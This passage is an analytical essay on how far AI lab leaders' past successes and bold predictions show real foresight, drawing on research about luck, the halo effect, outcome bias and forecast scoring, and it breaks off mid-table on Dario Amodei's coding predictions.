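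The result depends on how much a failure hurts the weaker group's chances of later success. If 20% of them recover from a failure instead of 5%, the share of high-quality people among those who fail and then succeed drops to 62.5%, just below the share among those who succeed twice. If resources multiply everyone's chances of success by the same factor, a success is equally strong evidence of quality with or without them.

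Resources can also help good people more than weak ones. Suppose that after a success, 90% of high-quality people succeed again but only 50% of low-quality people do, while after a failure, 85% of high-quality people and 95% of low-quality people fail again. Two successes are then the best record, giving a 73% chance that the person is high-quality. The worst record is a success followed by a failure, at 23%, compared with 37% for two failures, because high-quality people rarely fail once they have the resources that success brings, whereas nearly everyone fails without them.

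Denrell and colleagues add that successful underdogs are rare, so "more is better" is seldom a bad rule. In the table, only 230 of the 2,000 people fail and then succeed.

### Hockey players, songs and investors

The first real example is ice hockey. Canadian youth teams group players by calendar year of birth, so a child born in January is bigger and more mature than a teammate born in December, and tends to get more attention from coaches. Almost 40% of Canadian professionals have birthdays between January and March, and only about 10% between October and December. Yet among players who reached the National Hockey League (NHL), those with later birthdays tended to score more points and earn higher salaries. About 92.5% of Canadian NHL players came through the junior league. The other 7.5% earned 11% more on average and also scored more points.

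This fits the model, but other explanations fit too. Early setbacks may have made the players work harder, and the data leave out everyone who gave up. Denrell and colleagues also count every player who missed the junior league as an early failure, though some may have chosen another route.

The second example avoids the first of these problems, because songs cannot work harder. In the Music Lab experiment, Matthew Salganik and colleagues let people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group chose without seeing what others had done, and its downloads serve as a measure of each song's quality. Eight other groups of about 700 people each saw the songs ranked by earlier downloads in their own group, so popular songs got more attention. All eight groups started with no downloads, so the experiment in effect repeated the same contest eight times.

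Denrell and colleagues compared each song's share of downloads after the first 30 people with its final share. Songs that were popular early tended to be better, but of two songs that ended up equally popular, the one that started more slowly was usually the better one. Final popularity accounted for 31% of the variation in quality, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.3 in the shrinkage formula. The very best songs still tended to finish at the top, and later work suggests that popularity eventually reflects quality if enough people take part.

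Venture capital is the closest parallel to AI labs. The returns of successive funds from the same venture capital firm have a correlation of nearly 0.7, whereas mutual fund returns show almost no such persistence. If each fund's return were the firm's skill plus independent luck, this correlation would equal the reliability, meaning the share of the variation in returns that comes from skill, and skill would explain most of the difference between firms.

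By contrast, *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2020) found that if one more of an investment firm's first ten start-ups went public (sold shares on a stock exchange), its later start-ups were about 8% more likely to do so. Around half of this advantage came from the industries, places, years and stages of growth in which the firm invested. Early success predicted the results of as many as 50 later investments, though its effect faded. The study used 46,013 investments from 1961 to 2008, according to IESE (2019), the business school where Samila works.

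Nanda and colleagues then tested whether skill was the cause. They used the results of other investors in the same market to estimate how much of a firm's early success came from being in a good market. That part predicted later success as strongly as the firm's own record did. When successful firms moved into new industries and regions, they were no better than others at choosing promising ones. But after their early success, other investors invited them into more deals, and they could wait until a start-up had proved itself before investing. Adjusting for these changes removed most of the advantage that successful firms still had over others in the same market. Other researchers have found that start-up founders accept worse terms from prestigious investors, so a reputation is valuable whether or not the investor deserves it.

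Some personal skill may still be involved. The working paper cites a study by Michael Ewens and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, who found large and lasting differences between partners at the same firm. The firm's reputation can't explain those differences, although a partner's own reputation could.

Nanda and colleagues point out that investors should still prefer firms with good records, since access to the best deals raises returns however the firms got it. The same reasoning applies to someone choosing which AI lab's shares or software to buy, but not to a government that wants a leader's opinion about danger, because money and access don't make an opinion more accurate.

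### Labs with more money, chips and staff

AI labs have the same kind of feedback. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after the lab announced GPT-2, and announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023, less than two months after the release of ChatGPT. The money buys chips, and both attract researchers, who want to work where they can run the largest experiments.

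We can extend the two-attempt model to see how this affects a longer winning run. Suppose that after each success, a lab's chance of succeeding again is 70% if it is of high quality and 59.5% if it is not. Starting from even odds, one success raises the probability of high quality to 60%, and five in a row raise it to 74%, so the last four together add only 14 percentage points. If each success had been as informative as the first, five would have raised the probability to 88%.

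The scaling bet is a reason to think that resources can make up for weaker leadership. Amodei says he argued in 2017 that computing power and data matter far more than clever techniques. To the extent that he was right, a lab with plenty of both should keep producing better models even under fairly ordinary leaders, so its later models are weaker evidence of its leaders' skill.

It is also plausible that only a very capable lab can make good use of an enormous computing cluster. In that case, money widens the gap between good and bad labs, and repeated success is strong evidence of skill, but mainly of skill in execution. Foresight about scaling was most valuable before the money arrived, when few others were willing to pay for scaling.

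For that reason, OpenAI's early record deserves more weight than its later one. The lab had wealthy backers and well-known researchers, but in 2017 it was far behind Google in computing power, the resource that Sutskever thought mattered most. It developed GPT-1 and GPT-2 before Microsoft invested, which is more impressive than staying ahead with Microsoft's money.

Anthropic's founders lost access to OpenAI's computers and had to catch up with a larger rival, so their success is stronger evidence of skill. But they kept the reputation they had earned from GPT-3, which must have made it easier to raise money and hire. GPT-3 and Anthropic's growth are therefore not entirely separate evidence of Amodei's foresight, because part of the second success came from the first.

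A better test, which Nanda and colleagues applied to investors, would be how well people choose when they enter a field where their earlier success gives them little advantage. OpenAI's robotics work, which the lab abandoned, is one such case. It counts slightly against the idea that the lab was generally good at picking the right direction, but a single project is weak evidence either way.

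## Does predicting an unlikely success show good judgement?

Denrell and Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting a success hardly anyone else expected can be a sign of poor judgement. People who weigh evidence badly make more extreme predictions than careful people do, so they also make more of the extreme predictions that come true. A founder who was sure a technology would work when most experts thought it would fail may therefore have weighed the evidence badly, rather than seen something the experts missed.

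### Why people who overreact predict more of the big hits

Denrell and Fang began with a formal model in which forecasters see imperfect evidence about something new, such as a product not yet on sale. Because extreme outcomes are rare, very promising evidence is usually promising partly by chance, so a careful forecaster moves the estimate towards the average. A forecaster who trusts intuition takes the evidence at face value.

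To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the success of new products follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and call a product a big hit if its success is above 2. About 228 of every 10,000 products are big hits. Before launch, each forecaster sees a signal equal to the product's true success plus a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The signal then has a reliability of 0.5, so the best forecast is half the signal. If the signal is 3, a careful forecaster predicts 1.5 and an overreacting forecaster predicts 3.

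The careful forecaster therefore predicts a big hit only when the signal is above 4, whereas the overreacting forecaster does so whenever it is above 2. Over 10,000 products, the results are:

| Forecaster | Big hits predicted | Correct | Wrong | Average squared error, all products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 23 | 14 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Overreacting | 787 | 145 | 642 | 1.0 |

The overreacting forecaster correctly predicts about ten times as many big hits. If the two kinds of forecaster are equally common, someone who correctly predicted one particular hit has a 91% chance of being an overreactor. Even if only one forecaster in ten overreacts, the chance is 53%. Yet the overreactor's average squared error is 1, the same as that of someone who ignores the signals and predicts an average result for every product.

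Predicting a big hit is a bad sign about a forecaster's judgement, and being right only partly makes up for it. If overreactors and other forecasters are equally common, someone who predicts a big hit has a 97% chance of being an overreactor before anyone knows the result. That chance falls to 91% if the prediction comes true and rises to 99% if it doesn't.

Fang warns in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who don't understand this may give forecasting awards to "a procession of cranks", or promote managers who made a series of extreme predictions while neglecting the available data.

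### When a bold prediction is justified

The example assumes that all forecasters have equally good information and differ only in how they use it. Suppose a third kind of forecaster is careful and has signals with a reliability of 0.9. This forecaster predicts 175 big hits and gets 137 right, nearly as many as the overreactor, with only 38 mistakes. If all three kinds are equally common, the people who correctly predict a particular hit have an average squared error of 0.56, compared with 0.53 for all forecasters. We then learn almost nothing about a forecaster's general accuracy from a correct bold prediction. AI researchers who have run experiments that nobody else has seen may well be like the third forecaster, at least on the subject of those experiments.

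In the example, each forecaster also has to name a single number. A careful forecaster who sees a signal of 3 predicts 1.5, which is not a big hit. But the same forecaster can work out that the product has a 24% chance of becoming one, which is ten times the base rate. Someone who gives that probability has noticed that the product is unusually promising without overreacting to the signal.

Backing an unlikely project also doesn't require an extreme forecast. A 24% chance of getting back ten times the stake is worth taking, even for a careful investor who thinks they will probably lose the money. Many founders and investors may have made bold bets for this reason, so the argument applies only to those who were sure they would win.

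By the same reasoning, some people who failed to predict a hit still showed good judgement. *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) gives the example of people who thought Elvis or the Beatles unlikely to succeed. They were probably sensible given the evidence they had, and anyone who had predicted that the Beatles would outsell every other artist would have been right without good grounds.

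### Economists in the Wall Street Journal

Denrell and Fang tested their argument in two laboratory experiments and on real forecasts. In the laboratory, people whose wild predictions came true were remembered for them but were, on average, the worst forecasters. Denrell thinks personality was part of the reason. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, he found that people with a high tolerance for risk and nonconformity made the wild predictions.

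The real forecasts came from three years of the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists, who predicted interest rates and inflation. Denrell and Fang called an outcome extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. For each economist, they calculated the share of extreme outcomes for which that economist's prediction was also more than 20% away from the average. The correlation between this share and the economist's average error was 0.53, so economists who predicted more of the extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. The economist with the most correct extreme predictions, six, had the worst record, missing by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

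Sung Won Sohn had the most accurate forecast in the last period of the data, when he was one of the few to predict high inflation. He told the newspaper that he got the idea from visiting a Californian jeans maker who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two periods before. Fang adds in NYU Stern's *Prof. Christina Fang on experts who make bold economic predictions* that the result held for correct predictions of both extremely bad and extremely good outcomes, so it doesn't particularly support optimists or pessimists.

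A writer on the finance blog Daily Speculations asked why the data covered only mid-2002 to mid-2005 rather than a longer or more recent period. The writer also objected that the measure builds in the result, since people who often stray from the average forecast will naturally have larger errors.

The complaint about the measure is the weaker of the two. Straying from the average too often is the fault that Denrell and Fang think leads to correct extreme predictions. Their measure also counts only the occasions when the outcome was extreme. A forecaster who correctly predicted such an outcome would have had an unusually small error that time, which should have made the correlation smaller.

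The short period is a more serious problem. Every economist faced the same few surprises, so adding more economists does not add independent tests. If prices and interest rates had been less stable, someone who habitually predicted large changes might have had one of the best records. The study is good evidence that forecasters can get bold predictions right and still be inaccurate overall, but we can't use it to estimate how often this happens.

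There is also some doubt about why the economists made extreme predictions. Denrell says he chose this survey because its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic. But *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004), which studies the same panel, cites research suggesting that professional forecasters may gain from making more extreme predictions than accuracy would justify. Forecasters who exaggerate for attention may have better judgement than their published forecasts suggest. AI executives have similar reasons to exaggerate when they are raising money or hiring, so their internal memos and spending plans are more informative than their speeches.

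Denrell sometimes claims more than his evidence supports. He says that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all", and that even two of them are more likely to be a fluke. In the model, whether these claims are true depends on how many other predictions the person made and how good their information was.

### Looking only at the surprises

People rarely check forecasts when nothing unusual has happened. After a financial crisis, they ask who saw it coming, and after a technology succeeds, they ask who believed in it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this habit can make a deliberately bad forecaster look better than a perfect one.

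They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a forecaster could know in advance and a part that nobody could. The known part accounted for a third of the variance. A perfect forecaster predicted the known part, and a second forecaster always predicted the overall average. An "extremist" took the perfect forecast and added 2.5, which is two and a half standard deviations of the outcomes. The table shows the average squared error of each:

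| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error is about ten times the perfect forecaster's over all outcomes, but smaller over the largest 5%. Those outcomes were large mostly because of the part nobody could predict, so the perfect forecaster's predictions were too low for them, and the extremist's predictions, which are always too high, came closer.

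This gives forecasters a reason to predict disaster whatever they believe, and it can lead to unfair blame. Six Italian scientists and an official stood trial for failing to warn the public before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people. A court convicted them of manslaughter in 2012. The scientists won their appeal, and Italy's supreme court upheld their acquittal in 2015.

Researchers also make this mistake, even though *Forecaster's Dilemma* appeared more than ten years ago. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites two recent weather studies that scored forecasts only for cases where an extreme event occurred, so their scores did not penalise false alarms.

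Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted and then looking at what happened. If an economist gave a 10% chance of a financial crisis in each of many years, a crisis should have occurred in about 10% of those years. Grouping by the outcome makes even perfect forecasts look biased. Suppose a supermarket predicts average daily sales for thousands of items. Any item that sometimes sells will have a forecast above zero, so if we look only at the items that sold nothing on a particular day, every forecast seems too optimistic.

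To apply Tichy's advice to AI, we would collect all the confident predictions people made in, say, 2016 and see how many came true. If we instead start from the success of large language models and search for people who expected it, we favour those who make extreme predictions.

A person whose probabilities are too high can still give useful warnings, and it may be sensible to take precautions in response. Similarly, a smoke alarm that goes off ten times for every fire is worth having if fires are deadly and checking the kitchen is easy. When it goes off, the owner should check the kitchen but not conclude that the house is probably burning.

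### When the best results come from the most erratic people

*Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) showed that the very best performers may be less skilled on average than those just below them if chance affects some people's results more than others'.

Suppose there are 2,000 steady managers and 2,000 volatile ones, and half of each group is skilled. Steady managers run ordinary projects, which produce a good result 80% of the time if the manager is skilled and 20% if not. Volatile managers gamble on projects that produce a spectacular result 20% of the time if the manager is skilled and 15% if not. All other projects fail.

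| Result | Skilled managers | Unskilled managers | Share skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacular | 200 | 150 | 57% |
| Good | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Failure | 1,000 | 1,650 | 38% |

When we can't tell which managers gambled, one with a good result is more likely to be skilled than one with a spectacular result, because only gamblers get spectacular results and skill makes little difference to their chances. If we compare gamblers only with other gamblers, and the rest only with each other, a better result is still a better sign of skill.

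Whether a spectacular result indicates skill also depends on what it takes to achieve one. If unskilled volatile managers succeeded 2% of the time instead of 15%, 91% of those with a spectacular result would be skilled, and the best performers would again be the best choice. Denrell and Liu make the same distinction between extreme results that skill can produce and those that need luck. Warwick Business School's *Why following the market leader might not be your best business strategy* gives Microsoft's success as an example of a result that needed luck. An introduction to IBM's chairman gave the company an early foothold, and its growth then attracted more customers, because they needed software compatible with everyone else's.

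Several results from the same person would help to distinguish a skilled, steady manager, who does well in most years, from a volatile one, who has an occasional spectacular success among many failures. But *Distribution neglect in performance evaluations* (Awtrey et al., 2021) found that evaluators tend to neglect how consistent a person's performance has been. An evaluator who neglects consistency will pick the manager with the spectacular result.

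### Telling insight from habitual boldness

The most useful check on a bold prediction is the person's other predictions. In the example with the new products, suppose a forecaster has judged 100 products, predicted one big hit, and been right. This record is about 260 times as likely to come from a careful forecaster as from an overreacting one, who would usually have predicted seven or eight big hits. If the forecaster has judged only ten products, the same success is about five times as likely to come from an overreacting forecaster. At about 30 products, it is equally likely to come from either. A correct bold prediction can therefore be impressive, but only if we know of many times when the person could have made another one and did not.

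Such a check is worthwhile because accuracy can last. The year-to-year correlation was 0.65 among the tournament forecasters described by Slate Star Codex.

Credit should also depend on the probability the forecaster gave. Someone who gave an unlikely success a 25% chance when others gave it 2% deserves credit for seeing more than they did, and the paradox doesn't apply because 25% isn't an extreme forecast. That person should get less credit for certainty than someone who said 95%, but would also have lost much less credit if the success hadn't happened.

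The reasons someone gives for a prediction can provide further tests if they imply details that a lucky guesser would not have known. Suppose a person with real insight gets each such detail right 80% of the time, and a habitually bold person 50%. Each correct detail then favours insight over boldness by a likelihood ratio of 1.6. A single good explanation therefore helps but is rarely enough, because it would take five correct details, each an independent test, to outweigh the tenfold advantage that overreactors have in predicting big hits.

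The evidence on the people who bet on scaling is mixed. Amodei recalls giving scaling even odds in 2019, a forecast moderate enough to largely exempt him from Denrell and Fang's argument if he had written it down at the time. Sutskever's reasons correctly implied that hardware spending would grow, but his confidence about adversarial examples is the kind of mistake a habitually bold person makes. To separate insight from boldness, we would need a dated list of the research directions and technologies each of them assessed in those years, including the ideas they turned down, with the probabilities they gave. Someone with insight into scaling should have been confident about larger models but doubtful about other exciting ideas that later disappointed, while a habitual enthusiast would have been just as sure that household robots and driverless cars were about to succeed. Numerical predictions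 of a larger model's performance, written before the lab trained it, would be even better evidence, because they could have been wrong even if scaling worked. Such evidence is most likely to be in old funding proposals, hiring plans and research memos, most of which the labs hold.

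## Does success change how we see leaders and safety culture?

Most of those documents are private, so outsiders often rely on descriptions from journalists, former employees and experts. They call one lab's leader far-sighted and another's reckless, or say that a company has a strong safety culture, meaning that its staff habitually look for dangers and report them. The halo effect makes these descriptions less useful as extra evidence, because it leads people to think well of everything about a successful organisation.

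The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, after studying superiors' ratings of military officers. According to *Assessing business performance*, the ratings for intelligence, leadership and physical qualities were highly correlated. Thorndike concluded that the superiors had formed one general impression of each officer and applied it to every trait, although some correlation is natural because clever officers may also lead better. People seem to rate companies in the same way. For many years Apple came first on all nine attributes in Fortune magazine's poll of admired companies, including product quality and social responsibility.

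### Cisco in 2000, 2001 and 2003

In March 2000 Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, was the most valuable company in the world. The business press admired its attention to customers and its skill in choosing companies to buy, and credited its chief executive, John Chambers, with keeping it lean and humble. By April 2001 its market value had fallen by more than $400 billion. The next month Fortune wrote that Cisco had treated customers carelessly and made poor acquisitions. In November 2003, with profits recovering, Business Week put Chambers on its cover and described the Cisco of 2000 as a badly coordinated company on a buying binge.

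Rosenzweig argues that Cisco had hardly changed. Leadership and culture are hard to define, so people infer them from profits, which are easy to see. He offers little direct evidence that Cisco's practices stayed the same, and some of the criticism was fair, since the company wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory in 2001 after overestimating demand. But the articles of 2000 called Cisco's acquisitions disciplined, and those of 2003 called the same acquisitions, made by the same managers, indiscriminate. At least one of those descriptions was wrong, and in the years between them journalists had mainly learned how Cisco's business turned out.

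### Telling groups that they did well

Barry Staw tested the effect on 60 students in 1975, as Moody (2005) recounts in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Performance-Cue Bias*. The students worked in groups on a financial puzzle for half an hour. Staw then told some groups that they had done quite well and others that they had not, regardless of how they had done. Students who were told they had done well described their groups as more cohesive, better at communicating and more open to change. Another 60 students, who only heard and read about a group at work, gave similar answers.

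McElroy (1979), in *The Attribution Process and Organization Research*, ran a similar experiment with 164 students. Each group had four students and a leader who was secretly working for the experimenter and following instructions. Two students folded paper spacecraft while the other two observed. After five minutes, the experimenter told the group that it was among the best so far or among the worst, again regardless of its output. The students then rated the group and its leader. Each row of the table has its own scale:

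| What the students rated | Average after good news | Average after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Group's cohesion | 28.0 | 26.3 |
| Group's communication | 16.7 | 16.2 |
| How much the leader organised the work | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| Leader's consideration for members | 30.9 | 27.8 |
| Members' ability | 24.5 | 21.0 |

The difference in communication could easily be due to chance, so this part of Staw's result did not recur. McElroy analysed the students as if they had worked separately, which makes the small difference in cohesion less certain than it looks. The ratings of leaders are the most striking result, because the leaders' instructions did not depend on the feedback and the students had seen the behaviour they were rating before they heard the feedback.

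Moody combined 43 such comparisons, with 4,013 participants. On average, good news raised ratings by 0.65 standard deviations, so a typical person who heard good news gave a higher rating than about 74% of those who heard bad news. The effect was larger for general evaluations (0.98) than for reports of specific behaviour (0.52), and larger for ratings of groups (0.86) than of leaders (0.52). If the same is true outside experiments, descriptions of an AI lab's culture may be even less reliable than descriptions of its chief executive.

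All the studies were laboratory experiments with students, most of whom had never met the people they rated. Someone who has worked at an AI lab for years knows far more about the people there. But familiarity may help less than one would hope. McElroy reports that in an earlier replication he ran with Downey and Chacko, the effect was no weaker among groups with a shared history. Participants may also have simply been agreeing with the experimenter. *A Methodological and Substantive Note on the Performance-Cue Effect* tested this by letting people form their own impressions of how well a group had done, and concluded that the effect was real.

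Training raters may reduce the effect of success on their ratings. In the six comparisons with trained raters, the effect averaged 0.30, and the true effect could be zero. One promising method was to ask people to report only behaviour they could recall vividly and in detail. An interviewer studying an AI lab's safety culture should therefore ask about particular occasions, such as the last time someone delayed a release and what happened to that person, rather than ask whether the culture is good.

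James Meindl and his colleagues found a similar pattern, which they called "the romance of leadership". Rosenzweig reports that in their studies, the words people used to describe a leader depended heavily on the company's results. People saw the head of a thriving company as visionary and charismatic, and the head of a struggling one as hesitant or arrogant. Meindl and his colleagues concluded that there was no adequate theory of leadership that didn't rely on knowing how the company had performed.

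### Surgeons and gamblers

Outcome bias, which Duke calls "resulting", persists even when people know exactly what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from -3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and -0.05 when he died.

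*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated this case with 692 people, half of whom read that the patient himself had made the choice. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap may have been larger than in the original because each person saw only one version. Baron and Hershey's students saw both, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

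Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked said that the outcome should not affect the rating, yet their own ratings showed outcome bias. In the replication, only 44 people said this, and their ratings were biased too. Most of the others thought the outcome should count. The bias is therefore not just a slip that people would correct if someone pointed it out.

A physician might know something that the story leaves out, so Baron and Hershey also tested gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man could choose between $200 and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from -30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and -6.5 when he lost. They also rated the safe choice higher when they learned that the gamble would have lost.

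This bias could discourage caution at AI labs. If a safety team delays a release for a month of extra tests and finds nothing, the delay looks like a waste, although it may have been a sensible precaution. A manager who skips the tests and gets lucky looks decisive.

### Why thousands of articles do not help

For *Good to Great*, Jim Collins and his team reviewed more than 6,000 articles and interviewed managers about past events. Rosenzweig objects that most of the writers and managers already knew which companies had succeeded. Collecting more accounts does not remove an error they share, just as a longer track record does not remove luck that affects every result.

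Suppose a lab's safety culture deserves 5 out of 10, but everyone adds 2 points because the lab is successful. Each person also makes a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The average of 100 opinions has a random error of only about 0.2, so a survey will almost certainly give a score close to 7. Asking 10,000 people would reduce the random error further but leave the 2-point bias. Comparing the lab with a less successful rival would increase the bias if people mark the rival down for its lack of success.

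Rosenzweig calls data independent if knowledge of a company's performance has not biased it. Some of Collins's data met this standard, such as public records of how often top managers left and how many shares the board owned. Independent data also supported the computer maker Dell's reputation for efficiency, because Dell led other companies on measures such as how quickly it sold its inventory. Dell topped Fortune's list of admired companies in 2005, but two years later, after its results worsened, commentators accused it of complacency. Rosenzweig found no clear evidence that Dell had become worse in absolute terms, but Hewlett-Packard and Lenovo had improved.

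An AI lab's safety practices also leave records that don't depend on anyone's impression of the lab, such as how long it tested a model before release, whether outside evaluators had full access, how many days it took to report an incident, and whether a failed test ever stopped a launch. Opinions can be independent too, if people wrote them down before the results were known or gave them without knowing which lab they were judging. Experts who grade labs' safety practices usually know the labs' reputations, so their grades deserve more weight when they are based on records of what the lab did.

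### Google after ChatGPT

Google's reputation in AI has changed as sharply as Cisco's did. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. By 2021 it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but did not release it to the general public. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers told staff that a company its size had to be more careful about its reputation than a start-up. Much of the press treated this caution as the timidity of a slow bureaucracy. In February 2023 Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day, after an advertisement for its new chatbot contained a factual error. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, the business press celebrated a comeback and praised the company's long investment in research and in its own chips.

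That investment was not new. Google had been using AI chips of its own design since 2015, so it already had them when people considered it slow. But in April 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups, and it began to release products much faster. Some of the improvement in its reputation was therefore deserved, which makes Google a less clear example of the halo effect than Cisco.

Judging safety requires knowing which practices changed. The success of ChatGPT mainly showed that people wanted the product, so it doesn't settle whether holding back a chatbot was excessive caution or good judgement. Releasing models faster helped Google compete, but it isn't evidence that the company had become better at judging danger.

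A lab's safety culture can draw criticism even while the lab is succeeding. In May 2024, while OpenAI was growing rapidly, Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic, a rival, later that month, so he was not a neutral witness. But he had inside knowledge, and the halo effect would have made opinions of OpenAI more favorable, not less. His criticism is therefore more informative than praise from an outsider impressed by ChatGPT.

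### When one scandal colours everything

The halo effect can also be negative, when one visible failure lowers people's opinion of a whole company. In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people, and some commentators concluded that the company's whole culture had failed and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, should go. The pictures were good evidence that Google had tested that feature badly, and a reason to check how it tested others. They were much weaker evidence about whether Google could protect its models from theft or recognise a dangerous biological capability.

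People may mistakenly count one event several times. Suppose one lab in five is careless, and a scandal of this kind is three times as likely at a careless lab as at a careful one. The scandal then raises the probability that the lab is careless from 20% to 43%. But suppose an observer marks the lab down for testing, security, candour, leadership and culture because of this scandal, and then treats the five low marks as separate evidence. The observer would multiply the odds by three five times and get a probability of 98%.

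Some scandals justify a wider loss of trust. If a chief executive knowingly misleads the public about one test result, people have good reason to doubt the executive's other statements, which depend on the same person's honesty. An engineering mistake that the company reports promptly doesn't justify this wider doubt, and the prompt report counts in the company's favour.

### What success is still evidence of

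Staw's students may have been reasoning sensibly. They had no reason to doubt the feedback, and if cohesive groups do better, doing well is some evidence of cohesion. *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance* combined earlier studies and found a small but real link between the two. The link was stronger when researchers asked members how cohesive their group was than when researchers created cohesion in experiments. We would expect this difference if success improves people's opinion of their group, but it may also arise because experiments create only a weak form of cohesion.

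Success can also change how people behave. Farris and Lim (1968), in *Effects of Performance on Leadership, Cohesiveness, Influence, Satisfaction, and Subsequent Performance*, had 200 management students act out a workplace dispute. When the instructions gave a group a record of high performance, its leader became more supportive. Similarly, a profitable AI lab may really treat its safety staff better than one that is struggling to survive, but that improvement may not last if the lab stops making money.

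Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are fair evidence of a decision's quality when the decision-maker knew things the evaluator does not, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to mislead. AI labs know far more about their models than outsiders do, so outsiders should give some weight to how a lab's decisions turn out. They should give outcomes less weight as the lab discloses more about what it knew and why it acted.

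The remedy for the halo effect is to count success once and measure safety practice separately. In the earlier example, a success raised the probability that a leader had good judgement from 20% to 27%. If people praise every successful leader's judgement, the praise adds no evidence and the probability stays at 27%. Now suppose assessors who don't know whose work they are reading give high marks to 70% of leaders with good judgement and 30% of the rest, regardless of whether the leaders have succeeded. A high mark would then raise the probability from 27% to 47%. Because there are only a few frontier labs, assessors might still recognise whose work it is, so they should also have to cite the specific tests or decisions that justify each mark.

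## How accurate have AI leaders' dated predictions been?

Anyone can check a dated prediction without forming an opinion of the person who made it. The leaders of AI labs have made many, and some of the deadlines have passed. But most of the predictions didn't include a probability, which makes them harder to score than weather forecasts.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. When they say there is a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

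Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, five of which happen. Anna gives every event a 50% chance. Bruno gives an 80% chance to five events, four of which happen, and a 20% chance to the other five, one of which happens. Carla gives a 100% chance to the five events Bruno considers likely and a 0% chance to the other five.

| Forecaster | Squared gaps | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | ten of 0.25 | 0.25 |
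| Bruno | eight of 0.04, two of 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Carla | eight of 0, two of 1 | 0.20 |

Anna's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help us tell which events will happen. Carla separates the events that happen from those that don't as well as Bruno does, but she scores worse than him because she is overconfident.

The score also rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Forecasters can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when they say what they believe and are right about p.

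### Does forecasting skill last?

The best evidence comes from a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project. More than 2,000 volunteers started the first year. They gave probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could revise them until the question closed. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them a 45-minute lesson in probability. Working in a team and taking the lesson each improved accuracy in both years.

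After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters, about the top 2%, into five elite teams. If their results had been luck, they should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but they didn't. For forecasts made in the first week of a question, these "superforecasters" had an average Brier score of 0.25, while the other groups averaged between 0.38 and 0.46. This version of the score runs from 0 (best) to 2, and always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

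Working with other excellent forecasters probably helped the best forecasters keep their lead. If the year-to-year correlation of 0.65 mentioned earlier is used as the reliability, they should have lost about a third of that lead. They lost none, and the elite teams may account for the difference. Even if they had kept only two thirds, forecasting skill would be much more lasting than the influence chief executives seem to have on profits.

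The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and participants had to answer at least 25 a year to get paid. The head of an AI lab makes a few predictions over several years, usually about one industry. A long, scored record would be good evidence of foresight, but no AI leader has one.

### Amodei on AI-written code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei said that a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was not far off, adding, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" of it.

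The first deadline was therefore September 2025. Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written about a month after the deadline, took the charitable view that he meant Anthropic's, and still judged the prediction false. Claims about the company's code have varied a good deal since then:

| Date | Share written by AI | Who said so |
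|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 90%, "absolutely true" | Amodei, in an interview |
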